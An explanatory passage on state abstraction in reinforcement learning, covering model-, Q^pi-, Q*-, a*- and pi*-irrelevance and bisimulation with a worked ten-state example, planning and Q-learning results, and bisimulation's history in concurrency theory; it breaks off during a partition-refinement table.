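# Q*-irrelevance, bisimulation and the environment detail that value-preserving state abstractions discard

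## States, rewards, action values and what it means to merge states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. A state abstraction is a rule for treating several situations as one. Merging situations reduces the experience the agent needs, because what it learns in one applies at once to the others. Merging also discards information about the environment, and much of the theory concerns how much an agent can discard and still collect as much reward as before.

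Some details of an environment seem safe to discard. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes a simulated self-driving car whose sensors may pick up the colour of the buildings and the kind of trees along the road. Neither helps with driving, while the positions and speeds of the other vehicles do. *On the necessity of abstraction* (Konidaris, 2019) shows three chessboards that look quite different but hold the same position. A robot with a camera would have to discover that such boards are equivalent, but the chess program AlphaZero never had to, because its designers supplied the board as an 8-by-8 array of pieces.

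### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an expected reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. At each time step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state.

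In a Markov decision process (MDP), rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this "Markov property" as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The state can also include irrelevant details. If a designer adds the colour of a lamp that does nothing, the result is still an MDP, but a larger one than the task needs.

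An MDP also has a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. According to Konidaris, the transition probabilities describe how the environment operates, while the reward and discount factor describe the agent's objective. We can therefore classify rules for merging states by whether they depend only on the environment or also on the objective.

### Return, policy and value

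The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 2 that arrives one step later is worth 1 now. The same formula covers tasks that end, because by convention the agent then enters an end state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward.

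A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that takes action $a$ in $s$, whether or not $\pi$ would have chosen it, and then follows $\pi$. The optimal values $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ are the largest that any policy achieves, and $V^*(s)$ is the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ over the available actions.

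Because the return at one step equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the step after, the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. For an agent that behaves optimally from then on, this is the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

There is one such equation for each state-action pair. In a finite MDP with $\gamma$ below 1, the system has exactly one solution. Several policies may be optimal, since two actions can tie, but they all share the same $Q^*$.

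An agent that has $Q^*$ can act optimally by picking the action with the largest value in its current state. It does not have to look ahead, because the values already contain the results of looking ahead. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* stresses that the agent does not have to know anything about the environment's dynamics either. But $Q^*$ is hard to compute when there are many states, which is a good reason to want fewer of them. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day.

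### A ten-state example

Here is an MDP small enough to solve by hand. It has ten states, two actions (left and right), a discount factor of 0.5 and no randomness. Two of the states, A-red and A-green, differ only in the colour of a lamp.

| State | Left | Right | $Q^*$ (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-red | pays 1, ends | pays 0, ends | (1, 0) |
| A-green | pays 1, ends | pays 0, ends | (1, 0) |
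| B | pays 0, leads to C | pays 0, ends | (1, 0) |
| B′ | pays 0, leads to C′ | pays 0, ends | (1, 0) |
| C | pays 2, ends | pays 2, ends | (2, 2) |
| C′ | pays 2, ends | pays 0, ends | (2, 0) |
| D | pays 1, ends | pays 0.5, ends | (1, 0.5) |
| E | pays 3, ends | pays 0, ends | (3, 0) |
| F | pays 0, leads to A-red | pays 0, leads to E | (0.5, 1.5) |
| End | pays 0, stays | pays 0, stays | (0, 0) |

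We can fill in the last column by working backwards from the end of the task. When an action ends the task, its $Q^*$ is its reward, which gives the values for A-red, A-green, C, C′, D and E. In B, going left gives no immediate reward but leads to C, where the best action has value 2, so $Q^*(B, \text{left}) = 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The same calculation gives 1 for B′, because the best action in C′ is left, which also has value 2. In F, left leads to A-red, where the best action has value 1, and right leads to E, where it has value 3. Halving these gives 0.5 for left and 1.5 for right.

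A-red, A-green, B and B′ all have the same pair of optimal values, (1, 0), but only A-red and A-green give the same rewards and lead to the same places. The reward comes later from B and B′ than from A-red, and from B′ the agent can also make a mistake that it can't make from B. Optimal values don't reflect that mistake because an optimal agent never makes it.

Action values for a fixed policy can reflect this difference. Suppose the agent chooses by a fair coin flip in every state. From C it still collects 2 whichever action it takes, so $Q^\pi(B, \text{left})$ stays at 1. From C′ it collects 2 only half the time, an average of 1, so $Q^\pi(B', \text{left})$ drops to 0.5. Two states can therefore be interchangeable for an agent that acts optimally but not for one that sometimes chooses worse actions.

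### Learning with and without a model

The calculation above used the full table of rewards and transitions, which a learning agent starts without. A model-based agent estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from experience and then plans with its estimates. A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly, without learning to predict the next state.

In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) sorts algorithms by the function they estimate and treats direct policy learning as a separate family. Echchahed and Castro use "model-free" more broadly, to cover both value-based and policy-based methods. Abel acknowledges that the boundaries between families are loose, because many algorithms partly compute several of these functions.

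R-Max is a model-based algorithm that assumes any action it has not tried enough in a given state yields the highest possible reward. Planning with this assumption leads it to try those actions. Once it has enough data on an action in a state, it replaces the optimistic assumption with the measured reward and transition frequencies, then plans again.

The standard model-free case is Q-learning. The agent keeps one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. After taking $a$ in $s$, receiving $r$ and landing in $s'$, it moves that number part of the way towards a new estimate:

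$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. Under suitable conditions, the estimates converge to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so it usually acts at random some of the time.

Suppose a Q-learning agent starts in B with $\alpha = 1$ and all estimates at 0. It goes left, receives 0 and lands in C, where its estimates are still 0, so $Q(B, \text{left})$ stays at 0. It then collects 2 in C and updates its estimate there to 2. The next time it goes left from B, the update gives $0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which is correct. The update uses the transition from B to C, but the table stores only the resulting value. The finished entries for B are the same two numbers as those for A-red.

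That is suggestive, but it does not mean the agent has merged the two states, because a table still has a separate row for each.

### Abstractions and partitions

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, define an abstraction as a function $\phi$ from the original states (the "ground" states) to a set of abstract states. It merges two states when $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$. Any such function partitions the ground states, which means that each one belongs to exactly one group. Dean and Givan, in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997), call these groups blocks. It matters only which ground states share a block, not what the abstract states are called.

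An abstraction $\phi_1$ is coarser than $\phi_2$, and $\phi_2$ is finer than $\phi_1$, if $\phi_1$ merges every pair of states that $\phi_2$ merges, and possibly more. That is, $\phi_2(s) = \phi_2(s')$ always implies $\phi_1(s) = \phi_1(s')$. The finest abstraction puts each state in its own block, and the coarsest puts all states in one block. Many pairs of abstractions have no order. For example, an abstraction that merges only A-red with A-green is neither coarser nor finer than one that merges only B with B′, though one that puts all four states in a single block is coarser than both. Even the ten states of this toy world allow 115,975 different partitions, too many to go through by hand.

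Camera images allow far too many possible observations to list in a table. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead, and the part of the network that turns an observation into an internal vector is called the encoder. Echchahed and Castro describe learning a good encoder as learning a function $\phi$ too, except that its outputs are points in a continuous space. Two observations may map to nearby points without mapping to the same point, so merging becomes a matter of degree.

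### The smaller MDP

An agent using an abstraction passes each state through $\phi$ and chooses its action based only on the result. It must therefore behave the same way throughout a block, which can reduce its reward. Suppose an abstraction merges only E and F. Left is best in E and right is best in F, and the agent can no longer do both. If it is equally likely to start in either, its best policy is to go left in both, which loses nothing from E and 1 from F, an average of 0.5. Choosing at random does no better. Abel calls this gap the value loss of the abstraction, and notes that a small loss is necessary for good learning but does not guarantee it. An algorithm may still fail to find a good policy when one exists.

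For planning, one also needs rewards and transition probabilities for the abstract states, and here there is a difficulty, because merged states may have different ones. The common remedy is to average. Choose a weight $w(s)$ for each ground state so that the weights in each block add up to 1, and define, as lecture slides by Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison do:

$$\bar r(\bar s,a) = \sum_{s \in \bar s} w(s)\, r(s,a), \qquad \bar p(\bar s' \mid \bar s,a) = \sum_{s \in \bar s} \sum_{s' \in \bar s'} w(s)\, p(s' \mid s,a)$$

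Merging states produces a smaller MDP whose states are the blocks of merged states. States in the same block need to have the same actions available, and *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds this requirement into its partitions.

Merging A-red with A-green this way changes nothing, because the numbers being averaged are equal. If we instead merge A-red with B using equal weights, going left from the merged state gives a reward of 0.5, then either ends the task or leads to C, each with probability 0.5. No state in the original MDP behaves like this, and the original is deterministic. Yet the value of going left is $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 2) = 1$, which is correct for both states, and any other weights also give 1. The smaller MDP therefore has the correct action values even though its rewards and transitions misdescribe the original.

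Merging A-red with D, however, makes the value of going right a weighted average of 0 and 0.5. This value is wrong for at least one of the two states, although left is still the better action.

Abel gives another example of a useful falsehood, a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. Only the distance to the exit affects the value of an action, so a grid of $N \times M$ cells can shrink to $M$ abstract states, one for each row. If the abstraction merges the cells of just one row, the abstract state doesn't record which of those cells the agent is in, so it doesn't determine which cell the agent enters when it steps forward. The abstract MDP uses the weights to assign a probability to each possible next cell. No Markov transition rule on the abstract states can match every actual walk down the hall.

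The weights can also make the abstraction depend on behaviour. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 paper, weights differences in reward and transition by how often a particular policy visits each state. This permits much smaller abstract MDPs but ties the abstraction to that policy. Q-learning can avoid specifying weights. In the version that Walsh and colleagues give, the agent applies the usual update with $\phi(s)$ in place of $s$. The updates average over the agent's experience, so states it visits more often have more influence on the shared estimate.

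We still have to decide which states to merge. Walsh and colleagues list five conditions for merging, which range from preserving the whole one-step model (bisimulation) to preserving only the best action. States in the ten-state example differ in ways that some of these conditions preserve and others ignore. The lamp separates A-red from A-green, a delay separates A-red from B, and a possible later mistake separates B from B′. D differs from A-red only in the value of the worse action. E has the same best action as A-red and D, but the action yields three times as much reward there. Which of these differences may an agent ignore, and would the answer change if only the rewards changed?

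## Five exact conditions for merging states, from the strictest to the loosest

By the mid-2000s, researchers had proposed many rules for merging states, usually as part of a particular algorithm. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) compared these rules by what merged states must have in common. They defined five conditions and proved that an abstraction that meets one also meets every looser one. In the ten-state example, each condition after the first allows a pair of states to be merged that the condition before it does not.

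### What merged states must share

The strictest condition is model-irrelevance. It allows states $s_1$ and $s_2$ to merge only if every action $a$ gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of reaching each abstract state $\bar s'$:

$$r(s_1,a) = r(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in \bar s'} p(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in \bar s'} p(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

The second equation adds up probabilities over a whole block, so two merged states can lead to different next states, as long as the abstraction merges those next states too.

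The other four conditions compare values or best actions instead of rewards and transitions. Under $Q^\pi$-irrelevance, merged states have equal $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for every action and every policy $\pi$. Under $Q^*$-irrelevance, they need equal $Q^*(s,a)$ for every action, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Under $a^*$-irrelevance, they need only have the same best action, with the same value. Under $\pi^*$-irrelevance, they need only have the same best action, and its value can differ.

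For each condition, the table shows the coarsest allowed grouping of six of the ten states. Each of the other four states is in its own block.

| Condition | What merged states share | Coarsest blocks | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | Rewards, and probabilities of reaching each block | {A-red, A-green}, {B}, {B′}, {D}, {E} | 5 |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | Action values under every policy | {A-red, A-green, B}, {B′}, {D}, {E} | 4 |
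| $Q^*$-irrelevance | Optimal action values | {A-red, A-green, B, B′}, {D}, {E} | 3 |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | Best action and its value | {A-red, A-green, B, B′, D}, {E} | 2 |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | Best action | {A-red, A-green, B, B′, D, E} | 1 |

Walsh and colleagues match four of the conditions to older methods. Model-irrelevance corresponds to bisimulation, which Givan, Dean and Greig studied in MDPs. $Q^*$-irrelevance corresponds to several methods, including Chapman and Kaelbling's 1991 G algorithm. Abel describes this algorithm as growing a tree that divides the state space until a single Q-value adequately summarises each region. $a^*$-irrelevance corresponds to McCallum's 1995 work on "utile distinctions". McCallum's U-Tree algorithm uses statistical tests to decide which features of the state an agent can ignore.

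The idea behind $\pi^*$-irrelevance comes from Jong and Stone's *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (2005). They call a feature of the state "policy irrelevant" if some optimal policy can ignore it, and they argue that an agent has reason to ignore such a feature while learning. Walsh and colleagues list no earlier method for $Q^\pi$-irrelevance, and checking it directly would mean comparing values under every possible policy.

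The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) takes the usual view that bisimulation and model-irrelevance are the same condition. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* instead states that model-irrelevance implies bisimulation but not the reverse, so bisimulation can merge more states. The two conditions match term by term in the equations above, so the disagreement must come from a different definition of one of them.

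### Why each condition implies the next

Model-irrelevance preserves optimal values, by induction on the number of steps the agent has left. With no steps left, every state is worth 0. Suppose that with $k$ steps left, all states in a block are worth the same. With $k+1$ steps left, an action taken in two merged states gives the same reward and reaches each block with the same probability. Since states within a block are worth the same, the action has the same value in both. Letting $k$ grow gives merged states equal $Q^*$. The same argument applies to any fixed policy that acts the same way in merged states.

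A-red and A-green pass this test because they differ only in the colour of the lamp. A-red and B fail it because the reward comes a step later from B. $Q^\pi$-irrelevance still allows B to be merged with the two A states, because both actions in C give a reward of 2, so going left from B has value 1 under every policy. This merger discards information about when the reward arrives and what happens before it.

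$Q^\pi$-irrelevance requires equal values under every policy, including an optimal one, so it implies equal optimal values. The reverse does not hold. B and B′ have equal optimal values, but going left is worth less in B′ for the coin-flipping agent because it may make a mistake in C′.

If two states have the same optimal value for every action, they also have the same best action, with the same value. Every $Q^*$-irrelevant abstraction is therefore $a^*$-irrelevant, but the converse is false. An $a^*$-irrelevant abstraction can merge D with A-red, which discards the fact that going right instead of taking the best action lowers the return by 1 in A-red and only 0.5 in D.

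The last implication holds because states that share both a best action and its value necessarily share a best action. The converse fails because of E, where going left is also the best action but is worth 3, unlike in the other states. Once E is merged with them, the agent can still tell from the abstract state which action is best, but no longer how much that action is worth.

These conditions can differ greatly in how much they compress the state space. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes a chain of positions where action values depend on the distance to a reward. Different positions generally have different values, so merging by $Q^*$ merges few states. If the best move is the same at every position, $\pi^*$-irrelevance can put the whole chain in one block.

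### A policy that responds to the lamp

The words "every policy" need some care in the step from model-irrelevance to $Q^\pi$-irrelevance. We can add two states, G and H, to the example. All actions in both states give a reward of 0. Both actions in G lead to A-red, and both actions in H lead to A-green. If the abstraction merges A-red with A-green, it can also merge G with H under model-irrelevance, because both lead to the same block.

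A policy that goes left when the lamp is red and right when it is green collects 1 in A-red and 0 in A-green. Under this policy, either action is worth 0.5 in G and 0 in H, so G and H have different action values even though they meet the model-irrelevance condition.

The link holds if we consider only policies that act alike in merged states. This restriction matters little in practice, because an agent that sees only $\phi(s)$ can't follow any other kind of policy. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that the coarsest bisimulation preserves the distribution of returns, not just their average, for any policy defined on the merged states. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that a mismatch can also arise in the other direction, because a policy may mix its actions so that two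 states with quite different rewards and transitions look the same.

$Q^\pi$-irrelevance still implies $Q^*$-irrelevance under this restriction, but the argument is longer because an optimal policy might respond to the lamp when two actions tie. We start with any policy that acts the same way in merged states. By assumption, its action values are equal across each block, so we can switch every state in a block to the same highest-valued action. The improved policy also acts the same way in merged states, so we can repeat the step. In a finite MDP, this procedure ends at an optimal policy, whose action values, $Q^*$, are therefore equal across each block.

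Model-irrelevance directly implies $Q^*$-irrelevance, even without the restriction. *DeepMDP* (2019) notes that bisimilar states always have the same optimal action values. In the extended example, G and H are both worth 0.5 to an optimal agent.

A result about optimal values is easily confused with one about all policies. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, believe they have found a gap of this sort in a 2008 proof by Taylor, Precup and Panangaden about approximate merging. They write that one step holds for the optimal value function but not for the value functions of arbitrary policies.

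### Planning with the merged states

Suppose a designer knows the full MDP, builds the smaller one by weighted averaging, and solves it. Walsh and colleagues report that the solution is optimal in the original MDP under every condition except $\pi^*$-irrelevance, where it can be suboptimal.

The reason is that the other four conditions all give merged states the same optimal value. Write $V^*(\bar s)$ for the value that the states in block $\bar s$ share. Averaging the Bellman equation over the block then gives:

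$$\bar r(\bar s,a) + \gamma \sum_{\bar s'} \bar p(\bar s' \mid \bar s,a)\, V^*(\bar s') = \sum_{s \in \bar s} w(s)\, Q^*(s,a)$$

The left side is the value of an action in the smaller MDP, assuming that $V^*(\bar s')$ is the right value for each block the action can lead to. The right side is the weighted average of the action's true values in the merged states. For the shared best action, this average equals $V^*(\bar s)$ whatever the weights. For any other action, it is at most $V^*(\bar s)$, because none of the averaged values exceeds $V^*(\bar s)$. So $V^*(\bar s)$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation of the smaller MDP. Since that equation has only one solution, solving the smaller MDP gives the correct optimal values. If all the weights are positive, any action that is best for a block is also best in every state in the block.

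The conditions still differ in what else the smaller MDP preserves. Under $Q^*$-irrelevance, it has the correct value for every action. Under $a^*$-irrelevance, it has the correct best action and the correct value for that action, but its values for worse actions may be averages that match no real state, as when A-red and D merge.

With $\pi^*$-irrelevance, merged states can have different optimal values, and the equation above no longer makes sense. An abstraction that merges only A-red with E is allowed, because left is best in both, but it causes an error one step earlier, in F. Left from F leads to A-red and right leads to E, so the true values of the two actions are 0.5 and 1.5. In the smaller MDP, both actions give reward 0 and lead to the same abstract state. With equal weights, that state has value 2, and both actions in F appear to be worth 1. A planner that breaks the tie by going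 left loses 1 in value.

Changing the weights changes both numbers equally, so the tie remains. But a small change in reward can turn the tie into an error. If going left from F gave a reward of 0.1, its true value would be 0.6, still far below 1.5, but in the smaller MDP it would have a higher value than going right.

Jong and Stone give a four-state example in which this happens. In the first two states, one action gives no reward and leads to a state where the agent can collect 3. The other gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a state where the agent can collect at most 1. Without discounting, the first action can yield a total of 3 and the second at most 2. The two later states share an optimal action, so the feature that distinguishes them is policy irrelevant. But if the agent merges them, both earlier actions seem to lead to the same state, and it learns to choose the one with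 the immediate reward. Jong and Stone credit McCallum with the general warning that the distinctions an agent needs to represent an optimal policy may not be enough to learn one.

That warning also explains an apparent contradiction in Abel's thesis. Abel lists the value loss of $\pi^*$-irrelevance as zero, yet writes, in restating a theorem of Li and colleagues, that such abstractions do not always preserve the optimal policy. Value loss measures the best policy that an agent could express with the merged states. In the example above, "go right in F, and left in the merged state" is an optimal policy of this kind, but a planner that solves the smaller MDP has no reason to choose it.

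A method that tries whole policies and compares the rewards they actually collect could still find it, because going right from F earns more. Walsh and colleagues also note that policy search may work where value-based methods fail.

### Learning with the merged states

The results for Q-learning are weaker. According to Walsh and colleagues, Q-learning on the merged states converges and finds an optimal policy under model-irrelevance, $Q^\pi$-irrelevance and $Q^*$-irrelevance. All three conditions merge only states with the same $Q^*$, so one table entry can be correct for all of them. For example, if A-red and B share an entry for going left, experience in either state eventually moves it towards 1.

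Under $a^*$-irrelevance the estimates may never converge. If A-red and D share an entry for going right, experience in A-red moves it towards 0 and experience in D moves it towards 0.5. An agent that takes this action three times in A-red for every time in D will average 0.125. With the proportions reversed it will average 0.375. An agent usually changes its behaviour as it learns, so the proportions and the average may both keep shifting. A fixed behaviour policy removes the problem. In either case the greedy policy is still optimal, because the shared entry stays below 1, the value of going left.

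Under $\pi^*$-irrelevance, Q-learning can converge to the wrong policy. If A-red and E share their entries, both actions in F have the same target, which is half the value of the shared state. Further experience does not separate the two actions, because when the agent goes right from F and then collects 3, the reward raises the merged state's entry and therefore the estimates for both left and right. The agent may therefore go left forever, losing 1 each time, with no sign of the error in its estimates.

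The result for $Q^*$-irrelevance extends beyond MDPs. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies environments whose behaviour may depend on the entire history, and so may change over time. It shows that Q-learning can still converge if and only if the optimal action values depend only on the abstract state. The abstract states don't have to behave like an MDP. The proof requires the values to be exactly equal and leaves open whether approximate equality would be enough.

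*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about planning. In one of its examples, two observations have very different transition probabilities, so bisimulation would not merge them. Yet both have the value $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ whatever the agent does, and four observations can be merged into two abstract states without any loss.

These guarantees have a practical use in robotics. When a robot zooms in on part of a scene, it can no longer see the rest, so scenes that differ only elsewhere look identical. In *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention*, Gualtieri and Platt (2019) have the robot start with a wide view, then repeatedly choose a spot and zoom in before it moves its hand. They treat this narrowing as a state abstraction and identify a case in which Q-learning still finds an optimal policy. Choosing a hand pose in a single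 step, to within a millimetre and a degree in a cubic metre of space, would involve about $10^{17}$ possible actions, but if each zoom halves the region along each axis, the robot compares only eight positions at a time.

Tasks other than choosing actions call for different conditions. Off-policy evaluation, for example, estimates the return of one policy from data that another policy collected. Some methods reweight the data by how much more often the first policy would have reached each situation. These weights depend on what came before the situation, so *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) uses an MDP that runs backwards in time to derive conditions for preserving them as well as action values. Applying a forward and a backward abstraction in turn yields a smaller state space than existing single-step methods.

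### Which features each condition keeps

Walsh and colleagues compare $Q^*$-, $a^*$- and $\pi^*$-irrelevance in a small grid world. A state has $x$ and $y$ coordinates, a colour and a counter. The colour and the counter each take $d$ values and return to zero after reaching their limit. Besides moving, the agent can raise the counter by one, for a fixed penalty of 1, or the colour by one, for a penalty of 1 plus the current colour number. Neither action brings the agent closer to a reward, so an optimal agent never takes them.

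All three conditions let the agent ignore the counter. The colour affects the cost of only one action, so it changes $Q^*$ even though that action is never the best one. The $y$ coordinate affects how much the agent can still earn but not which action is best. $Q^*$-irrelevance therefore needs colour, $y$ and $x$, $a^*$-irrelevance needs $y$ and $x$, and $\pi^*$-irrelevance needs only $x$.

With $d = 10$, the colour and counter multiply the number of grid positions by 100. Preserving $Q^*$ reduces that factor to 10, and preserving only the best action and its value removes it. Keeping just $x$ gives the smallest state space, but standard planning on it produces a suboptimal policy. Walsh and colleagues conclude that $a^*$-irrelevance gives the smallest abstract MDPs on which planning is guaranteed to be optimal. $Q^*$-irrelevance therefore keeps more than optimal planning needs, because it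 also preserves the exact values of suboptimal actions.

To use any of these conditions to speed up learning, a designer must first be able to check it. Checking model-irrelevance takes only the rewards and transition probabilities, but checking $Q^*$-, $a^*$- or $\pi^*$-irrelevance requires some knowledge of the solution, which the agent is still trying to find. Walsh and colleagues get around this by solving several small tasks and working out which features matter in each. When the agent moves to a larger task of the same kind, it keeps every feature that mattered in at least one of the small ones. If there are too few small tasks, or the new task is unusual, the agent may drop a feature it needs.

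Jong and Stone also carry abstractions from one task to another, and they show how hard it can be to recognise an irrelevant feature from learned values. In one state of their four-state example, both actions are worth 3, but a run of Q-learning estimated them at 3.00 and 2.60. Judging by that run alone, only one action was optimal and the irrelevant feature mattered. They ran Q-learning 25 times and applied a statistical test to the results, rejecting irrelevance when the p-value was below 0.05. The p-values were 0.731 and 0.367 for the irrelevant feature in the two places they tested it, and 0.001 or less for the relevant one.

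They then tried the test on a simulated taxi with 500 states. The passenger's destination should matter only after the taxi has picked the passenger up. The test found it irrelevant at every taxi position when the passenger was waiting in the upper left corner. Once the passenger was inside, the test found it relevant everywhere except in four squares, where driving north was always a good choice. Each of the 25 runs took about 75,000 steps, for a total of nearly two million. Collecting this much data is reasonable only if the agent can use the result in other tasks.

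Policy irrelevance can mislead a learner, so Jong and Stone give the agent an extra action instead of merging the states outright. This action starts a temporary routine, and the agent ignores the feature only within that routine. If ignoring it leads to poor results, the agent learns not to start the routine.

### Permission to merge

All five conditions restrict which states an abstraction may merge, but do not require it to merge any. Abel writes each condition as a one-way implication: if two states have the same abstract state, they share the property in question. States that share the property may still have different abstract states. The finest abstraction, which keeps every state separate, therefore meets all five conditions.

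Model-irrelevance allows two groupings of the six states in the table if the other states stay in blocks of their own, one that merges A-red with A-green and one that doesn't. Under the same assumption, $Q^\pi$-irrelevance allows 5 groupings, $Q^*$-irrelevance 15, $a^*$-irrelevance 52, and $\pi^*$-irrelevance all 203 possible groupings. Walsh and colleagues point out that several of the older methods, including some that preserve $Q^*$, don't reach the coarsest grouping their condition allows.

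If an agent's abstraction is $Q^*$-irrelevant, it therefore keeps enough information to recover the optimal action values, but it may keep much more. A Q-learning agent with separate rows for A-red and A-green satisfies $Q^*$-irrelevance even though it still distinguishes the colour of the lamp. The theorems imply that an agent could ignore the lamp and lose nothing. Whether a particular learning process leads it to do so is an empirical question.

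Two merges can also be allowed separately but not together. Jong and Stone's definition of policy irrelevance requires only that merged states have some optimal action in common. Both actions are optimal in C, so it can merge with E, where left is best, or with F, where right is best. It can't merge with both, because E and F have no optimal action in common. Jong and Stone mention a similar case in which two features of a state give the same essential fact, and the agent can ignore either feature but not both.

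Model-irrelevance is defined using the blocks of the abstraction it tests, so whether two states can merge depends on which other states are merged. G and H, for example, can merge only if A-red and A-green do. Separating the two lamp colours later therefore requires separating G from H, and then any states that were merged only because they led to G and H.

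## Bisimulation: equal rewards now and equivalent states next

The circular form of model-irrelevance comes from concurrency theory, the study of programs that run at the same time and interact. Researchers in that field used bisimulation to decide when two programs behave the same, and Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to MDPs in a 2003 paper.

### From vending machines to MDPs

Sangiorgi's *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction* (2012) illustrates the problem with an office vending machine. A customer inserts a coin, presses the tea or coffee button, and collects the drink. A faulty replacement takes the coin and then offers only tea or only coffee, and the customer can't control which. Both machines allow the same sequences of events, so comparing sequences can't distinguish them, but a customer who wants tea will notice the difference. The colour of the machine is irrelevant,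 like the colour of the lamp in the ten-state example.

A bisimulation pairs states so that any action possible in one is also possible in the other, and each result of the action in one is paired with a result of the same action in the other. Once a coin is inserted, both buttons work on the good machine but only one works on the faulty machine, so no bisimulation can pair their states.

The matching has to work in both directions at every step. In 1971 Robin Milner published a one-way version called simulation. Following Sangiorgi, *where simulation came from* (2025) presents it as a step toward bisimulation. Suppose one machine always serves tea after a coin, while another sometimes serves tea and sometimes goes dead. Each can simulate the other. The unreliable machine can copy the reliable one by serving tea, and a dead machine does nothing that the reliable one would have to copy. They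 are not bisimilar, because the reliable machine can still serve tea after the other has gone dead.

Milner first defined the two-way version in stages. At stage 0, all processes count as equivalent. At each later stage, two processes stay equivalent only if they can match each other's moves and end up in processes that were equivalent at the previous stage. Jeffrey (2011), in *Robin Milner, 1934-2010*, quotes Milner recalling that David Park, who was reading Milner's book, told him the result "isn't a maximal fixed point".

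The flaw appears when a process has infinitely many options. Suppose one process can choose any whole number $n$, take $n$ steps and stop, while another can do the same or run forever. No finite stage separates them, because the first can always choose an $n$ large enough to last until that stage. But whichever $n$ it chooses, it eventually stops, while the other may still be running. Park fixed this by calling any relation with the matching property a bisimulation and defining equivalence by the largest one. For an MDP with finitely many states, the two definitions agree, and Milner's stages become a practical algorithm. Jeffrey notes that these stages were already implicit in Moore's 1956 method for shrinking finite automata.

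Larsen and Skou's 1991 version of bisimulation covers probabilistic transitions by requiring paired states to have the same probability of reaching each class of equivalent states. Givan, Dean and Greig added rewards, which *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) describes as a slight change. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces a related, older condition to Kemeny and Snell (1960), who called a Markov chain "lumpable" if grouping its states leaves a process that is still Markov.

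### A definition that refers to itself

A bisimulation of an MDP is a grouping of states into classes that satisfies the two model-irrelevance equations, one for equal rewards and one for equal probabilities of reaching each class. To check a proposed grouping, we treat its classes as given and test whether both equations hold.

Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example where the sum over a class matters. An agent looks for a goal cell in a grid that has an exact copy, and half the time when it moves, it jumps to the other layer. The copy doubles the number of states but doesn't change the task. If the chance of jumping were only 10%, a cell and its copy would lead to any particular next cell with different probabilities. They would still be bisimilar, because each would lead with probability 1 to the class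 that contains the next cell and its copy.

An MDP can have many bisimulations, but one is always coarser than all the others. Two bisimulations can be combined by grouping states connected by a chain, in which each state shares a class with the next in at least one of the two bisimulations. Each combined class is a union of the first bisimulation's classes, and also of the second's. Neighboring states in a chain have equal rewards and equal probabilities of reaching each class of the bisimulation that groups them. They are therefore equally likely to reach each combined class, since that probability is the sum over the classes it contains. The same is true of any two states in a chain, so the combined grouping is also a bisimulation. Combining all the bisimulations of a finite MDP this way gives the coarsest one.

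Policy irrelevance has no such guarantee. In the ten-state example, it allows C to merge with E or with F but not with both.

### Refining the ten states

Partition refinement finds the coarsest bisimulation by starting with every state in one block and splitting blocks only when necessary. It first groups states by their rewards for each action. It then splits any block containing states from which the same action leads to different blocks. If transitions are random, it compares the probabilities of reaching each block. It repeats the transition check until no block splits.

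| Step | Blocks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All ten states together | 1 |
| Group by reward | {A-red, A-green}, {B, B′, F, End}, {C}, {C′}, {D}, {E} | 6 |
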